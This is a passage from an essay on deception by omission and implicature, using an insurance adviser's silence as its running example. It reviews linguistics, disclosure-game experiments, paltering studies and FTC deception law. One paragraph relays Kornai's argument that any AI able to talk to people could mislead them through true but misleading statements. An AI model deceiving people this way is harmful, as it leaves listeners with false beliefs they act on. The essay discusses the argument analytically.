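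If a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam, people take her to mean that not all of them did. Her statement would still be true if all of them had passed, but people would then expect her to say so. John Stuart Mill described the same inference in 1867, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. Someone who says he saw "some of your children" today probably did not see them all, because otherwise he would have said so. Mill added that this holds only if the speaker must have known whether the children he saw were all of them. Ana's expected disclosure rate was made up of the same two conditions, that the speaker would know the fact and that he would say it if he did.

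How much information a conversation requires depends on its purpose, and two people can understand that purpose differently. If the adviser thinks Ana is going to Lisbon for the museums, he will think "covers medical costs abroad" is about as much as she needs to know. If Ana thinks he knows about her skiing trip, she will expect him to say more. Both can be following Grice's maxim, and Ana still ends up with a false belief.

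The linguist Stephen Levinson later proposed that listeners rely on three rules of thumb, or heuristics.

| Heuristic | Everyday example | In the insurance office |
|---|---|---|
| What is not said is not so | "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" suggests that there isn't a cone on it as well | The adviser mentions no exclusions, so there are none |
| What is simply described is typical | The same sentence suggests that the pyramid rests directly on the cube | "Medical costs" means the bills from an ordinary holiday accident or illness |
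| What is oddly described is not normal | "She caused the car to stop" suggests that she didn't just press the brake | "The policy responds to expenses of a medical nature" makes a customer wonder what the catch is |

For off-piste skiing, the first two heuristics can give different answers. If what the adviser doesn't say is not so, there is no exclusion. But if he is only describing typical cases, his sentence may not apply to off-piste skiing, because most holidays don't involve any. What counts as typical depends on the listener's own plans. A customer on her way to Lisbon will think of food poisoning, but Ana has booked a week in the Alps and is thinking of a broken leg on a mountain, so both heuristics lead her to conclude, mistakenly, that there is no exclusion.

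The first heuristic must also be limited to alternatives that stand out. When someone is describing toy blocks, "a blue pyramid" rules out a cone but not a speck of dust. An exclusion for skiing stands out to Ana, but no particular exclusion stands out to Ben.

A speaker can cancel these inferences without contradicting himself, for example by saying that the policy covers medical costs abroad but not those from off-piste skiing. He may also try to disown them afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* quotes an account by Dinges and Zakkou on which a speaker has deniability if he can make it irrational for his audience to have reasoned as they did. The adviser could tell Ana that he was only giving her an outline. That would be a good answer if he had handed her the exclusions page and told her to read it, but not if he had offered to go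 through everything that mattered.

### Are the inferences automatic?

Levinson held that listeners make these inferences by default, sometimes before they have heard the end of the sentence. Others, such as Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, think listeners work them out from the context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments allow for some automatic meanings but give reasoning a larger part than linguists first assumed. The dispute matters for Ana's case because, if her inference is automatic, she will draw it from a clueless trainee as readily as from an expert, and will then have to reject it.

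People draw some of these inferences much more often than others. In one experiment, everyone who heard "sometimes" concluded "not always", but only 4% of those who heard "ugly" concluded "not hideous". In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rate depends on how strongly listeners expect the unused alternative. If a friend says that a film was good, you are more likely to conclude that it wasn't amazing than that it wasn't funny, because "amazing" is the more obvious alternative to "good".

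They estimated these expectations with two language models that were already old, BERT and GPT-2. They gave the models phrases such as "big, but not" and measured the surprisal of each stronger word, which is lower when the model gives that word a higher probability of coming next. In 1,363 sentences from recorded telephone calls, people read "some" as "not all" more strongly when "all", or a word like it, had lower surprisal. The correlation of −0.43 accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation.

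The researchers then looked at 148 pairs of words from four earlier experiments. The probability the models assigned to the exact stronger word predicted people's inferences in only one experiment, while the probability they assigned to any word with a similar meaning did so in three. So listeners seem to compare what a speaker said with an idea she could have expressed, whatever the wording. Ana probably had no particular wording in mind either. "Except off-piste skiing" and "marked runs only" would both have warned her.

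Hu and colleagues also warn that researchers who measure such inferences can mistake a prior belief for an inference. People who hear that a film started at 2:30 will agree that it didn't finish at 2:30. They seem to infer this from the speaker's choice of "started" over "finished", but they would have believed it anyway, because a film can't start and finish at the same time. Researchers who surveyed the adviser's customers could make the same mistake with Ben. He would say that he was covered, and they might blame the adviser's silence for a belief that Ben already had.

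In these experiments, the speaker always says less than she might have. Other researchers have studied the opposite case, in which she says something the listener would have taken for granted.

### What happens when a speaker states the obvious

In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) gave participants a story in which John comes home from the grocery store. His flatmate Susan tells their other flatmate, Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" People normally pay for their groceries, so Peter may wonder why Susan mentioned it. One explanation is that John usually doesn't pay.

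The researchers wrote 24 stories like this and ran three experiments with 700 American participants in each. Participants rated how often John usually paid, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Some of the ratings came from people who had read a story that ended before Susan spoke, and others from people who had read what she said. These are the averages across all the stories:

| Susan's words | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark |
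|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Ratings did not fall when Susan said that John had bought some apples, which people don't take for granted. They also hardly changed when the story had already explained that John was broke and often didn't pay, since her remark was then informative. The exclamation mark can't explain the whole effect, because "Oh yeah, and" had almost as large an effect. But without any sign that Susan was emphasizing her remark, the effect shrank by more than half.

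A later study of many more situations found that a plain remark could have the opposite effect. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 450 everyday situations, each with one follow-up that other Americans had rated as likely and one they had rated as unlikely. In one situation, a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss, then either stops there, adds "She meant it", or adds "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Participants rated how likely Anahita generally is to mean it when she thanks her boss, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The study recruited 575 people and collected 13,500 ratings.

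The emphatic version made people think that Anahita usually doesn't mean it, as Kravtchenko and Demberg would have predicted. The plain version made them think that she means it more often than they would otherwise have supposed. They seem to have treated it as just another piece of evidence about her. Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories in the earlier experiments, some of which explicitly discussed people's habits, had primed readers to think about what was unusual. That seems plausible, because every participant in those experiments also read stories about people like the John who often didn't pay. Unperceptive participants are a less likely explanation, because Chi and colleagues invited only people who had passed a test of reading between the lines, which 43% of test-takers failed.

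Emphasis had a stronger effect when the conclusion reflected badly on someone, as it does on Anahita. The pattern was simpler for unusual events. When the speaker said Anahita had been in tears, people thought she cried in front of her boss more often than they would have guessed otherwise, with or without the emphasis.

An adviser who tries to be thorough could run into both effects. If he boasts that a policy covers broken legs on the marked runs, a customer may wonder what sort of policy wouldn't, and trust this one less. If he mentions that it excludes avalanche rescue, she may think that avalanches are common. Neither experiment was about insurance or exclusions, so this is a guess about how far the findings extend.

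### Deception by default

Kornai argues that exploiting these defaults is a very successful way to deceive people without lying. His main example is a promotional video of a truck moving along a highway. Viewers assumed that its engine was driving it, because that is how trucks normally move, but it was rolling down a slope too gentle to notice. The company later pointed out that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power.

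A deceiver can make people believe something false without saying it. He can arrange a situation, or say something true, from which they will conclude it unless they have evidence against it. To sell a useless painkiller, he can film a cheerful pensioner saying, "I feel much better today". Viewers will assume that the pensioner felt worse yesterday and that the drug made the difference. Similarly, Kornai thinks people form attitudes on the spot from a few examples, so someone who wants the public to oppose temporary leave for prisoners can talk about one prisoner who committed a terrible crime while on leave, and never discuss the policy's general effects.

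Kornai thinks that a rule against lying can work, within limits, but that nobody can formulate a similar rule against lies of omission, because there are infinitely many relevant facts. A recipe writer, for example, cannot tell cooks to check for everything that could be wrong with their ingredients, and has to trust them to assume that their carrots are not radioactive.

Kornai then argues that an AI system able to talk to people will also be able to deceive them. To communicate something true, a speaker has to find words that will lead the listener to it, without spelling out everything the listener can fill in. This takes knowledge of what words mean and how people draw inferences, and probably some understanding of their beliefs and desires. Deceiving the listener takes the same knowledge. A system could have all of it without sharing those beliefs or desires, just as adults can predict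 what a child will think and want without thinking or wanting it themselves. He takes this to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

The argument about ability is convincing. No one could build an adviser able to explain a policy clearly to Ana but unable to mislead her about it. The argument that no rule is possible is weaker. Speakers can't be required to state every relevant fact, because there are infinitely many, but a rule could forbid them to choose words in order to make a listener believe something the speaker thinks is false. The truck company would have broken that rule and the recipe writer would not have, though neither stated every relevant fact.

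Such a rule would not stop an adviser from misleading Ana through carelessness. To avoid that, he would have to ask what she was likely to conclude from his words and check whether it was true. If, as Kornai argues, communicating well requires the knowledge that a deceiver needs, then a good communicator already has much of what he needs to notice when he is about to mislead someone by accident. He still has to use that knowledge, and it has to be about the person he is addressing.

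### Experts, novices and other cultures

Kornai notes that people who know less are easier to deceive in this way, because they have fewer facts that could block a default. Knowledge also changes what people infer. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. Bob infers that it was sunny there and that she spent time outdoors. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same answer leaves him as puzzled as before.

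Cleo's expertise protects her from the adviser's sentence because she knows which exclusions are standard, but it could also make her easier to mislead when another broker leaves something out. Suppose another broker describes a policy from a cheap new insurer. Cleo thinks there is an even chance that it contains an unusual exclusion, and a 90% chance that the broker would mention one if it did. Ana started with the same numbers, so if the broker says nothing, Cleo's probability also falls to 0.09. Ben would learn almost nothing from the same silence because he can't tell an unusual exclusion from a standard one. Experts are hard to mislead about what is standard in their field, but they can be easier to mislead than laypeople about departures from it, because they rely on one another to point them out.

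Some defaults come from a whole society. When people hear that the baby cried and the mother picked it up, they take her to be the baby's own mother, because they presume that mothers look after their own babies. A listener from a place where several women usually share the work might not assume this. Similarly, volunteers carry out mountain rescue in Britain and charge nothing, so a British skier may never think of a rescue as something that costs money. In Switzerland, she or her insurer can expect a bill. She and a Swiss skier could therefore hear the same sentence about "medical costs" and make different assumptions about whether those costs include a rescue helicopter.

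We can learn little about differences like this from the experiments on redundant remarks. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose activities that they expected people from different backgrounds to see in much the same way. Chi and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, because their material mentioned things like Thanksgiving. These choices made sense, since an experimenter studying what people do with a shared assumption first has to find one that they share, but an adviser at an airport can't choose his listeners this way.

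## How people read silence in experiments

Economists have studied silence for more than forty years, usually the silence of a seller who knows how good a product is but doesn't have to tell the buyer. They have an exact theory of what the buyer should conclude, so experimenters can measure how far real people depart from it. By that theory, Ana should have concluded the opposite of what she did.

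### Unravelling

The theory comes from Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version of it in 1981. In their models, a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can check whatever he says. Suppose insurance policies come in five equally common qualities, from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best), and customers pay more for policies they expect to be better. Each seller knows the quality of his own policy.

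If all the sellers kept quiet, customers would expect the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then get less than their policies are worth, so they would prove how good they are. Once they have spoken, only sellers with a 1, a 2 or a 3 are still silent, and customers should expect a 2 from them. The seller with a 3 then has a reason to speak too.

| Sellers still silent | Quality to expect from a silent seller | Who now gains by speaking |
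|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. When it is complete, only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, so customers should assume that a silent seller is the worst one.

The earlier formula gives the same result. A seller in this theory always mentions good news (r = 1) and never volunteers bad news (d = 0), so his silence about off-piste skiing proves that the policy excludes it. Ana used d = 0.9 and r = 0, and concluded that the policy probably didn't exclude it. Both calculations are correct, but Ana assumes the adviser's job is to warn her, while Grossman and Milgrom's buyers assume he wants to sell.

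Unravelling also requires the customer to be certain that the seller knows the quality. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the customer is unsure. Suppose there are a hundred sellers, twenty at each quality, and one in five at each level never found out what he is selling. These twenty have nothing to reveal, and their policies average 3. A seller who knows that he has a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The 52 silent sellers (the twenty who don't know, sixteen with a 1 and sixteen with a 2) would have an average quality of 2.08. That is slightly better than a 2, so the unravelling stops with sellers who have a 2 keeping quiet and sellers who have a 3 speaking up.

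If only one seller in ten were ignorant, sellers with a 2 would do better to disclose it, and only those with a 1 would stay silent. So some sellers who know what they are leaving out benefit from silence because other sellers are ignorant. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) cites laboratory experiments consistent with this, in which senders disclosed less when they were less likely to be informed.

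### What receivers guess

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the true number. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

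Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran nearly the same game with students at the University of Maryland. Sixty students played it for fifty rounds without feedback. Another sixty played a version in which each sender had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither.

| Secret number | How often senders showed it, with one number | How often senders showed it, with two numbers |
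|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |

In the one-number game, the numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.8, and receivers guessed 2.25. Receivers would have guessed 3 if they had ignored the silence, so they did treat it as bad news, but they moved only about three-fifths of the way from 3 to 1.8. They were right not to guess 1, the correct guess in theory, because real senders also withheld some 2s and 3s.

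The two-number game is closer to the insurance office, because a sender can show one number and withhold the other, as the adviser says one true thing about the policy and leaves out another. Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious. They thought receivers would guess 1.75 for a number withheld beside a visible one, compared with 1.97 when both were hidden, and they revealed 1s and 2s twice as often as senders with one number did. But receivers guessed 2.58 on average for numbers they couldn't see, although these averaged about 1.9. With only thirty receivers in each version, the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that seeing one number made receivers more suspicious about the other.

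Senders are partly responsible for the failure of unravelling. Farina and Leccese mention an earlier experiment in which the receiver was a computer, which could not be naive, and people still disclosed less than they should have. But receivers' naivety also persists. When Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, added consultation and a realistic context to the game, receivers remained about as naive as before.

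When Jin and colleagues told players the result of each round, senders disclosed more as the game went on. When players also took turns in both roles, disclosure became almost complete. A player who has withheld a 2 as sender knows that other silent senders probably have low numbers too. Insurance customers rarely get such feedback, because most never make a claim and so never find out what their adviser left out.

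### Films without reviews

Hollywood studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it until it opens. The first evening's audience then has no reviews to read, and could take their absence as a warning. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics, who later ranked these films on average 32 percentile points below the others.

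If audiences had allowed for this, films withheld from critics would have earned about as much as reviewed films of the same quality. They earned 20% to 30% more, after adjustments for things like budget, advertising and genre. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put the difference at 10% to 30%. Viewers also rated the withheld films lower than critics' scores would have predicted, perhaps because they had expected something better.

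Brown and colleagues warn that withholding a film from critics may not be what made it earn more. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they presumably choose ones that a good trailer can sell. An acclaimed film is unlikely to have earned more without its reviews. The difference in earnings was also small and statistically insignificant for films from 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld about 6% of releases. It came mainly from films released from 2006 to 2009, when they withheld about 18%. Studios may have learned that withholding worked, while audiences showed no sign of becoming warier after several years of disappointing films.

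Box-office figures don't show whether a viewer noticed the missing reviews and thought little of it, or never looked for any. A viewer who noticed underestimates how much silence means, while one who never looked is more like Ben, for whom the question never came up.

### What never comes to mind

An experiment at the University of Bonn, reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), suggests that the second kind of mistake is common. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw more numbers from a source that favoured their guess. If they had said "above", it showed them every number above 100 and added lower ones only when needed to make up three. All the participants had passed a test on these rules, so they could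 work out that any missing number was below 100, and so about 70 on average.

In one task, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. Someone who averages only the visible numbers would answer 130, while someone who counts each missing number as 70 would answer 110. A control group saw 70s in place of the missing numbers, and their average answer was 110. The main group's average was 119.

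Enke then worked out which method each person used most often. For 60% of participants, it was either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them altogether.

The difficulty of the correction is unlikely to explain why people ignored the missing numbers. In other versions of the experiment, adding a reminder about the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half. Making the visible numbers more awkward to average increased it, even though the missing number was just as easy to work out. Many people also ignored missing numbers that the computer had left out at random, when there was no bias to correct and they only had to remember that the numbers existed.

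Feedback made no difference here. Participants who first did six practice tasks, and learned the right answer after each round, were just as neglectful afterwards. This may be because the right answer showed them that they had been wrong but not why. In Jin and colleagues' game, by contrast, a receiver who guesses 3 and then learns that the number was 1 can attribute the mistake to little except the sender's silence.

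### Hopes and star ratings

People also read silence differently depending on what they want to be true. Hagenbach and Saucet had receivers take an intelligence test and guess their own rank, with a reward for accuracy. A sender knew the rank and could describe it vaguely but not falsely, for example by saying that the receiver was in the top ten. If the sender profits from flattering the receiver, the receiver should take "in the top ten" to mean tenth, since the sender would have named any better rank.

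Across 2,000 games, receivers were clearly less sceptical when scepticism meant accepting a poor rank than when the ranks were meaningless. When the sender profited from making them look bad, so that a sceptical reading flattered them, they were about as sceptical as with meaningless ranks. Receivers who scored higher on the test were better at making the sceptical inference, but some receivers also seem to have avoided it because they disliked its conclusion.

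Ana would like to ski off-piste without worrying, so she may be too ready to believe that the adviser would have warned her. But she also has a strong reason to get the answer right, because a mistake could cost her £30,000. The participants in this experiment risked only their self-esteem and a small payment, so the experiment can't show which motive would be stronger for her.

Other information also affects how people read silence. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) studied senders and receivers who could both see a clue to the sender's secret. The better the clue made things look, the less senders disclosed, and the higher receivers guessed when they heard nothing. Suppose a comparison website gives an insurer four stars. Customers use the rating to guess whatever an adviser leaves out, so an adviser with a flaw to hide has less reason to mention it. Chen and Jin found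 that receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the clue. This loss of information was greatest when the clue was moderately accurate, because it was then good enough to sway people but not to replace what the sender had withheld.

### Judging the person who left it out

In most of these games, players meet a new stranger each round. In ordinary life, people can remember who kept things from them, and children seem to start doing this early. In "Sins of Omission" (2014), Hyowon Gweon and colleagues had six- and seven-year-olds watch a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. Children who knew that the toy had more functions rated the teacher lower than children who knew that it had only one, although the demonstration was the same. In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated a new toy. Six-year-olds who had seen the teacher leave functions out had, in effect,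 lowered their d for that teacher, and they explored the new toy more widely.

Adults also consider why a speaker left something out. As the experiments on unreliable speakers showed, they stop reading anything into a person's choice of adjectives if that person chooses them badly. They can also be lenient. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a study in which a speaker looks into a refrigerator and says that there are bananas and apples, without mentioning the pears. When participants wrote down why she might have left out the pears, they attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often if she was not a native speaker of the language.

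This adds a third factor to the expected disclosure rate, d, because an adviser has to be able to explain the exclusion as well as know about it and be willing to mention it. If Ana buys her policy from an adviser with halting English, and thinks there is a one in five chance that he would skip the exclusion because he couldn't explain it, her d falls from 0.9 to 0.72. After his silence, she would put the probability of an exclusion at 0.22 instead of 0.09, and she would buy the extra cover.

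### Misleading people with the truth

Speakers often prefer a misleading truth to a lie. In "Artful Paltering" (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues define paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression, and they found that it was common in negotiations. People who paltered tended to stress that everything they had said was true, while the people they misled cared about the impression they got, and judged the paltering more harshly if it came in answer to a direct question. The adviser and Ana could have the same argument after her accident, although she would have a better case if she had asked him about skiing.

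Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, studied how speakers choose between misleading someone and telling them nothing useful. They first asked 96 psychology students at the University of Leuven to imagine situations in which they had something to hide. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he has gambled. Across all the situations, students told the full truth 37% of the time and said something true but misleading, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", equally often. They changed the subject or said something equally uninformative 15% of the time, and lied outright 10% of the time.

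People choose misleading answers more often than evasive ones, presumably because an evasive answer makes the listener suspicious. But a misleading answer has to contain some truth, which a suspicious listener may use to work out the rest. To study this trade-off, researchers had people play a pirate who must give an explorer a true hint about buried treasure. The explorer has four maps, only one of them genuine. The more false maps a misleading hint would have ruled out, the less often players chose it.

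The players were much worse at allowing for the explorer's suspicions. In the first experiment, 120 students learned that the hint would come from a random member of a six-man crew, and that the explorer knew how many of the crew were deceivers. Whether there were one or five made no detectable difference to the students' choices. In the second experiment, the researchers told players whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. Players now chose misleading hints far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. So people do exploit trust, but they may not notice how much of it there is unless someone tells them. A well-meaning adviser who failed in the same way would not see that Ana relies on him.

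### From the laboratory to the insurance office

The naive receivers in these experiments ignore silence and so keep a false belief they already had, whereas Ana formed a new belief from the adviser's silence. If she had ignored it, as Enke's participants ignored the missing numbers, she would have stayed at 0.5 and bought the extra cover. The experiments are good evidence that people react too little to silence from someone with an interest in hiding things. They are much weaker evidence that silence reassures people, because the experimenters told the receivers how the senders earned their money, and few people who know that the other player profits from their optimism will expect him to volunteer bad news.

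An insurance customer has fewer clues that something is being left out than the students in these experiments had. Jin and colleagues' receivers knew that there was a secret number, that the sender knew it, and that he could reveal it by pressing a button. In Farina and Leccese's version, the screen even showed the words "No message" where the number would have been. A customer gets no such notice when an adviser fails to mention off-piste skiing, so real customers are probably less alert to silence than the students were. But Ana can ask questions, which the students couldn't do. Unlike the senders in these games, her adviser may also want her to return next winter or fear a complaint. Either would give him a reason to mention exclusions, so her trust in him may be reasonable.

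Enke found that people cluster at two extremes, so the average customer can be a poor guide to how customers will react. Suppose half of the adviser's skiing customers reason as Ana does and end up at 0.09, while the other half ignore his silence and stay at 0.5. Their average is about 0.3. With the earlier figures, a customer at 0.3 faces an expected loss of about £90 and would pay £30 for the extra cover. An adviser who pictured this average customer would conclude that his silence did no harm, but the half who reason as Ana does would ski uninsured.

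He would do better to find out which kind of customer he has, perhaps by asking whether she has ever made a claim. A customer whose insurer once refused to pay is less likely to take silence for good news. If he has no time for questions, he could at least say that the policy has exclusions. Enke's reminder was no more specific, and it reduced the neglect by about half. But a customer who doesn't know what insurers usually exclude would still have to think of skiing herself.

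## Judging omissions when the listener is unknown

Ana's adviser could have asked her where she was going. The insurer that employs him also puts "covers medical costs abroad" on its website, where 10,000 people it will never meet read the sentence before they buy. Some are like Ana and others are like Cleo. The insurer can't find out which readers are which, but it can estimate how many there are of each and how much they lose if it doesn't mention off-piste skiing.

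### Ten thousand readers

Suppose 600 of the readers will ski off-piste, and 400 of those assume they are covered. As before, each has a 1% chance of an injury that costs £30,000 to treat, and extra cover costs £30. About four of the 400 will be injured, and their treatment will cost about £120,000 in total. If the website had warned all 400, they would have spent £12,000 on extra cover instead. The omission therefore costs them about £108,000, an average of £270 each.

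A warning also takes up the time of everyone who reads it, including the 9,400 who will never leave a marked run. If the sentence "It does not cover off-piste skiing" takes five seconds to read, and people value their time at £18 an hour, or half a penny a second, the warning costs each reader 2.5p, or £250 in total. It is worth adding even if only one of the 400 takes notice.

The £108,000 doesn't measure how much the website misled people. If 300 of the 400 already thought they were covered before they opened the page, the insurer's silence created at most 100 false beliefs and didn't correct the other 300, though the warning would help all 400 equally.

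Now suppose the policy has forty exclusions. A warning about any one of the other 39 would save readers only £500 in total, because few people race motorcycles or pack a hearing aid in their suitcase. The full list would take over three minutes to read, at a cost of £10,000, and would save £127,500. So if everybody read to the end, the insurer would have no reason to leave anything out.

But people stop reading partway through. If the insurer lists its exclusions alphabetically, off-piste skiing might come twenty-fifth. If one in ten of the remaining readers stops before each new sentence, only 7% would get that far.

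| What the website lists | Readers who see the off-piste warning | Savings from all the warnings | Cost of reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-piste skiing only | 90% | £97,200 | £225 |
| All forty exclusions, off-piste skiing first | 90% | £101,200 | £2,200 |
| All forty exclusions, in alphabetical order | 7% | £12,200 | £2,200 |

The alphabetical list saves readers about an eighth as much as the single sentence does, although it is complete and looks impartial. Listing off-piste skiing first solves most of the problem. Even then, the single sentence would be better if the list's length made one reader in twenty skip it entirely.

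To do these sums, the insurer needs to know roughly how many of its readers ski off-piste, how many of those wrongly think they are covered, and what an accident would cost them. The adviser needed the same facts about Ana's beliefs and stakes, but the insurer needs them only for its readers as a group and doesn't have to know what any particular reader believes.

The law professor Richard Craswell proposed defining deceptive advertising in much this way in *Interpreting Deceptive Advertising* (1985). He called an advertisement deceptive if it leaves some consumers with a false belief and the advertiser could cost-effectively change it to reduce the harm. Judging whether an advertisement is deceptive therefore requires comparing it with others the company could have run. The website's sentence counts as deceptive under this definition because five more seconds would protect hundreds of people.

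Under Craswell's test, oddly, an advertisement that misleads 400 people is not deceptive if every alternative would be worse. It seems more natural to say that it misleads them but the advertiser has a good excuse. The test is still a good guide to what the insurer should write, whether or not we call the advertisement deceptive.

### Meaning, purpose and effect

Courts rarely make such calculations. Klass (2012), in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*, distinguishes three methods that American law uses to identify deception: interpreting what someone said, examining their purpose, and predicting the effect on other people's beliefs.

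A court uses the ordinary rules of conversation that Grice described to work out what a statement meant in context, then checks whether that meaning was true. In one case, a company buying an oil storage site from Texaco asked repeatedly about leaks, and Texaco disclosed one leak but not others. The appeals court held that mentioning one leak could imply that Texaco knew of no others. Similarly, an adviser who is asked which sports are excluded and mentions only scuba diving could imply that no others are.

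Courts can interpret silence too. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer had news that would raise the price: the War of 1812 had ended. The seller's agent allegedly asked whether there was any such news, and the buyer said nothing. The US Supreme Court held that he had no general duty to share what he knew, but it apparently sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether his silence after the question amounted to a false answer.

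Some deceivers say nothing that a court could interpret. In an English case of 1813, a shipowner kept his vessel afloat so that the buyer would not see its rotten hull. Klass points out that he would not have been guilty of concealment if he had kept it afloat only because the dry dock was full. A law based on purpose can cover tricks that nobody thought to ban in advance, but only if someone can prove what the deceiver intended. It does not cover an adviser who forgets to mention an exclusion, though other parts of the law do. Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, argues that philosophers should follow lawyers in recognising negligent deception.

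The third method is to test what people come to believe. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, gave about 800 recent mortgage customers either the existing disclosure form or a redesigned one and tested what they understood. Those with the new form understood more. The researchers didn't have to decide whether the old form was false or whether anyone had meant it to confuse people.

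This method is the closest to the 10,000-reader calculation, and it can handle true statements that mislead and disclaimers that nobody notices. But Klass argues that it works only for messages that many people receive in much the same form, because research is expensive and a unique conversation can't be repeated. His example is a dance school that allegedly flattered a widow of 51 into buying 2,302 hours of lessons for more than $31,000 over sixteen months.

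The insurer could easily test its website by showing half its visitors the extra sentence and asking all of them whether the policy covers off-piste skiing. A court judging the adviser's conversation with Ana would have to rely on what his words meant or why he chose them. A chatbot is an intermediate case because it may talk to millions of people but words its answer differently for each.

### A reasonable buyer of Danish pastry

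The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) sets out three conditions. A seller must have said, done or left out something likely to mislead. The buyers it misleads must be interpreting the seller reasonably. And the matter must be "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. This last condition is close to what we have called a stake. The FTC takes buyers' preferences as given, so it doesn't need to decide whether they are right to care about the matter.

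The second condition protects sellers from strange interpretations. The statement quotes an earlier decision, which said that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable without being the most common one, and misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough.

The 400 misled skiers are 4% of the website's readers but two-thirds of those who will ski off-piste, so whether they are a significant minority depends on which group they are compared with. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC partly settles this by considering how a reasonable member of that group would react. An insurer would therefore take a greater risk by running the same sentence in a skiing magazine than in a newspaper, even though Ana might read it in either.

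Sometimes the FTC also wants evidence of what buyers believed beforehand. It dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska because the FTC's lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand. The souvenirs alone were not enough to prove that assumption.

### The tractors

The FTC discussed silence most fully in its *International Harvester* decision. The company made tractors whose petrol could get hot enough to boil, then shoot out and catch fire if a farmer opened the fuel cap. The company had noticed a pattern of accidents by 1955. In 1963 it began telling buyers of new tractors not to open the cap while the engine was hot or running, but it didn't mention the jets of fuel, and it left the manuals for older models unchanged. In 1980 it sent 630,000 customers a clear warning. One person is known to have been killed and eleven burned.

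The FTC (1984) disagreed with a judge who had found the company's silence deceptive. It accepted that a half-truth can be deceptive, and so can silence if the circumstances make it imply something false. For example, buyers assume that any car can do 55 miles an hour, so a company selling one that could manage only 35 would have to tell them. Offering a product for sale also implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose. This was true of the company's tractors, because there had been only twelve known accidents among some 1.3 million of them in over forty years.

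That left pure omissions, where the circumstances "do not give any particular meaning" to the seller's silence. The FTC declined to treat these as deceptive, even when they leave a buyer's false belief uncorrected. It reasoned that buyers' possible misconceptions are as diverse as "the entire range of human error", so a duty to correct them would have no practical limit. Pure omissions also don't generally reflect a deliberate act by the seller, so the FTC could not presume that forcing the seller to speak would do more good than harm.

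The decision illustrates the first reason with shoppers who might want to know the sodium content of canned beans or the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A seller can't tell which customers care about which facts, so he would have to tell everyone everything, and even a full-page newspaper advertisement would hardly have room for it all.

Half-truths raise the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. A seller could qualify any statement in endless ways, but a statement makes some misconceptions much more likely than others. Someone who hears "covers medical costs abroad" may well form a false belief about broken legs, but is no more likely than before to form one about Chile. The seller therefore has fewer misconceptions to check for after making a statement, though there may still be dozens.

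The FTC still held that the company's silence was "unfair", a separate offence that requires a serious injury, no benefits that outweigh it, and victims who could not reasonably have avoided it. The FTC therefore has to weigh costs against benefits, including the cost of finding out what customers wrongly believe. The 1980 warning campaign had cost about $2.8 million, which the FTC thought was not large compared with the injuries the campaign could have prevented. It also thought that a clear warning in the manual might have been enough. It refused to put an exact value on a life, but said it would not want companies to spend millions preventing "a bruised elbow".

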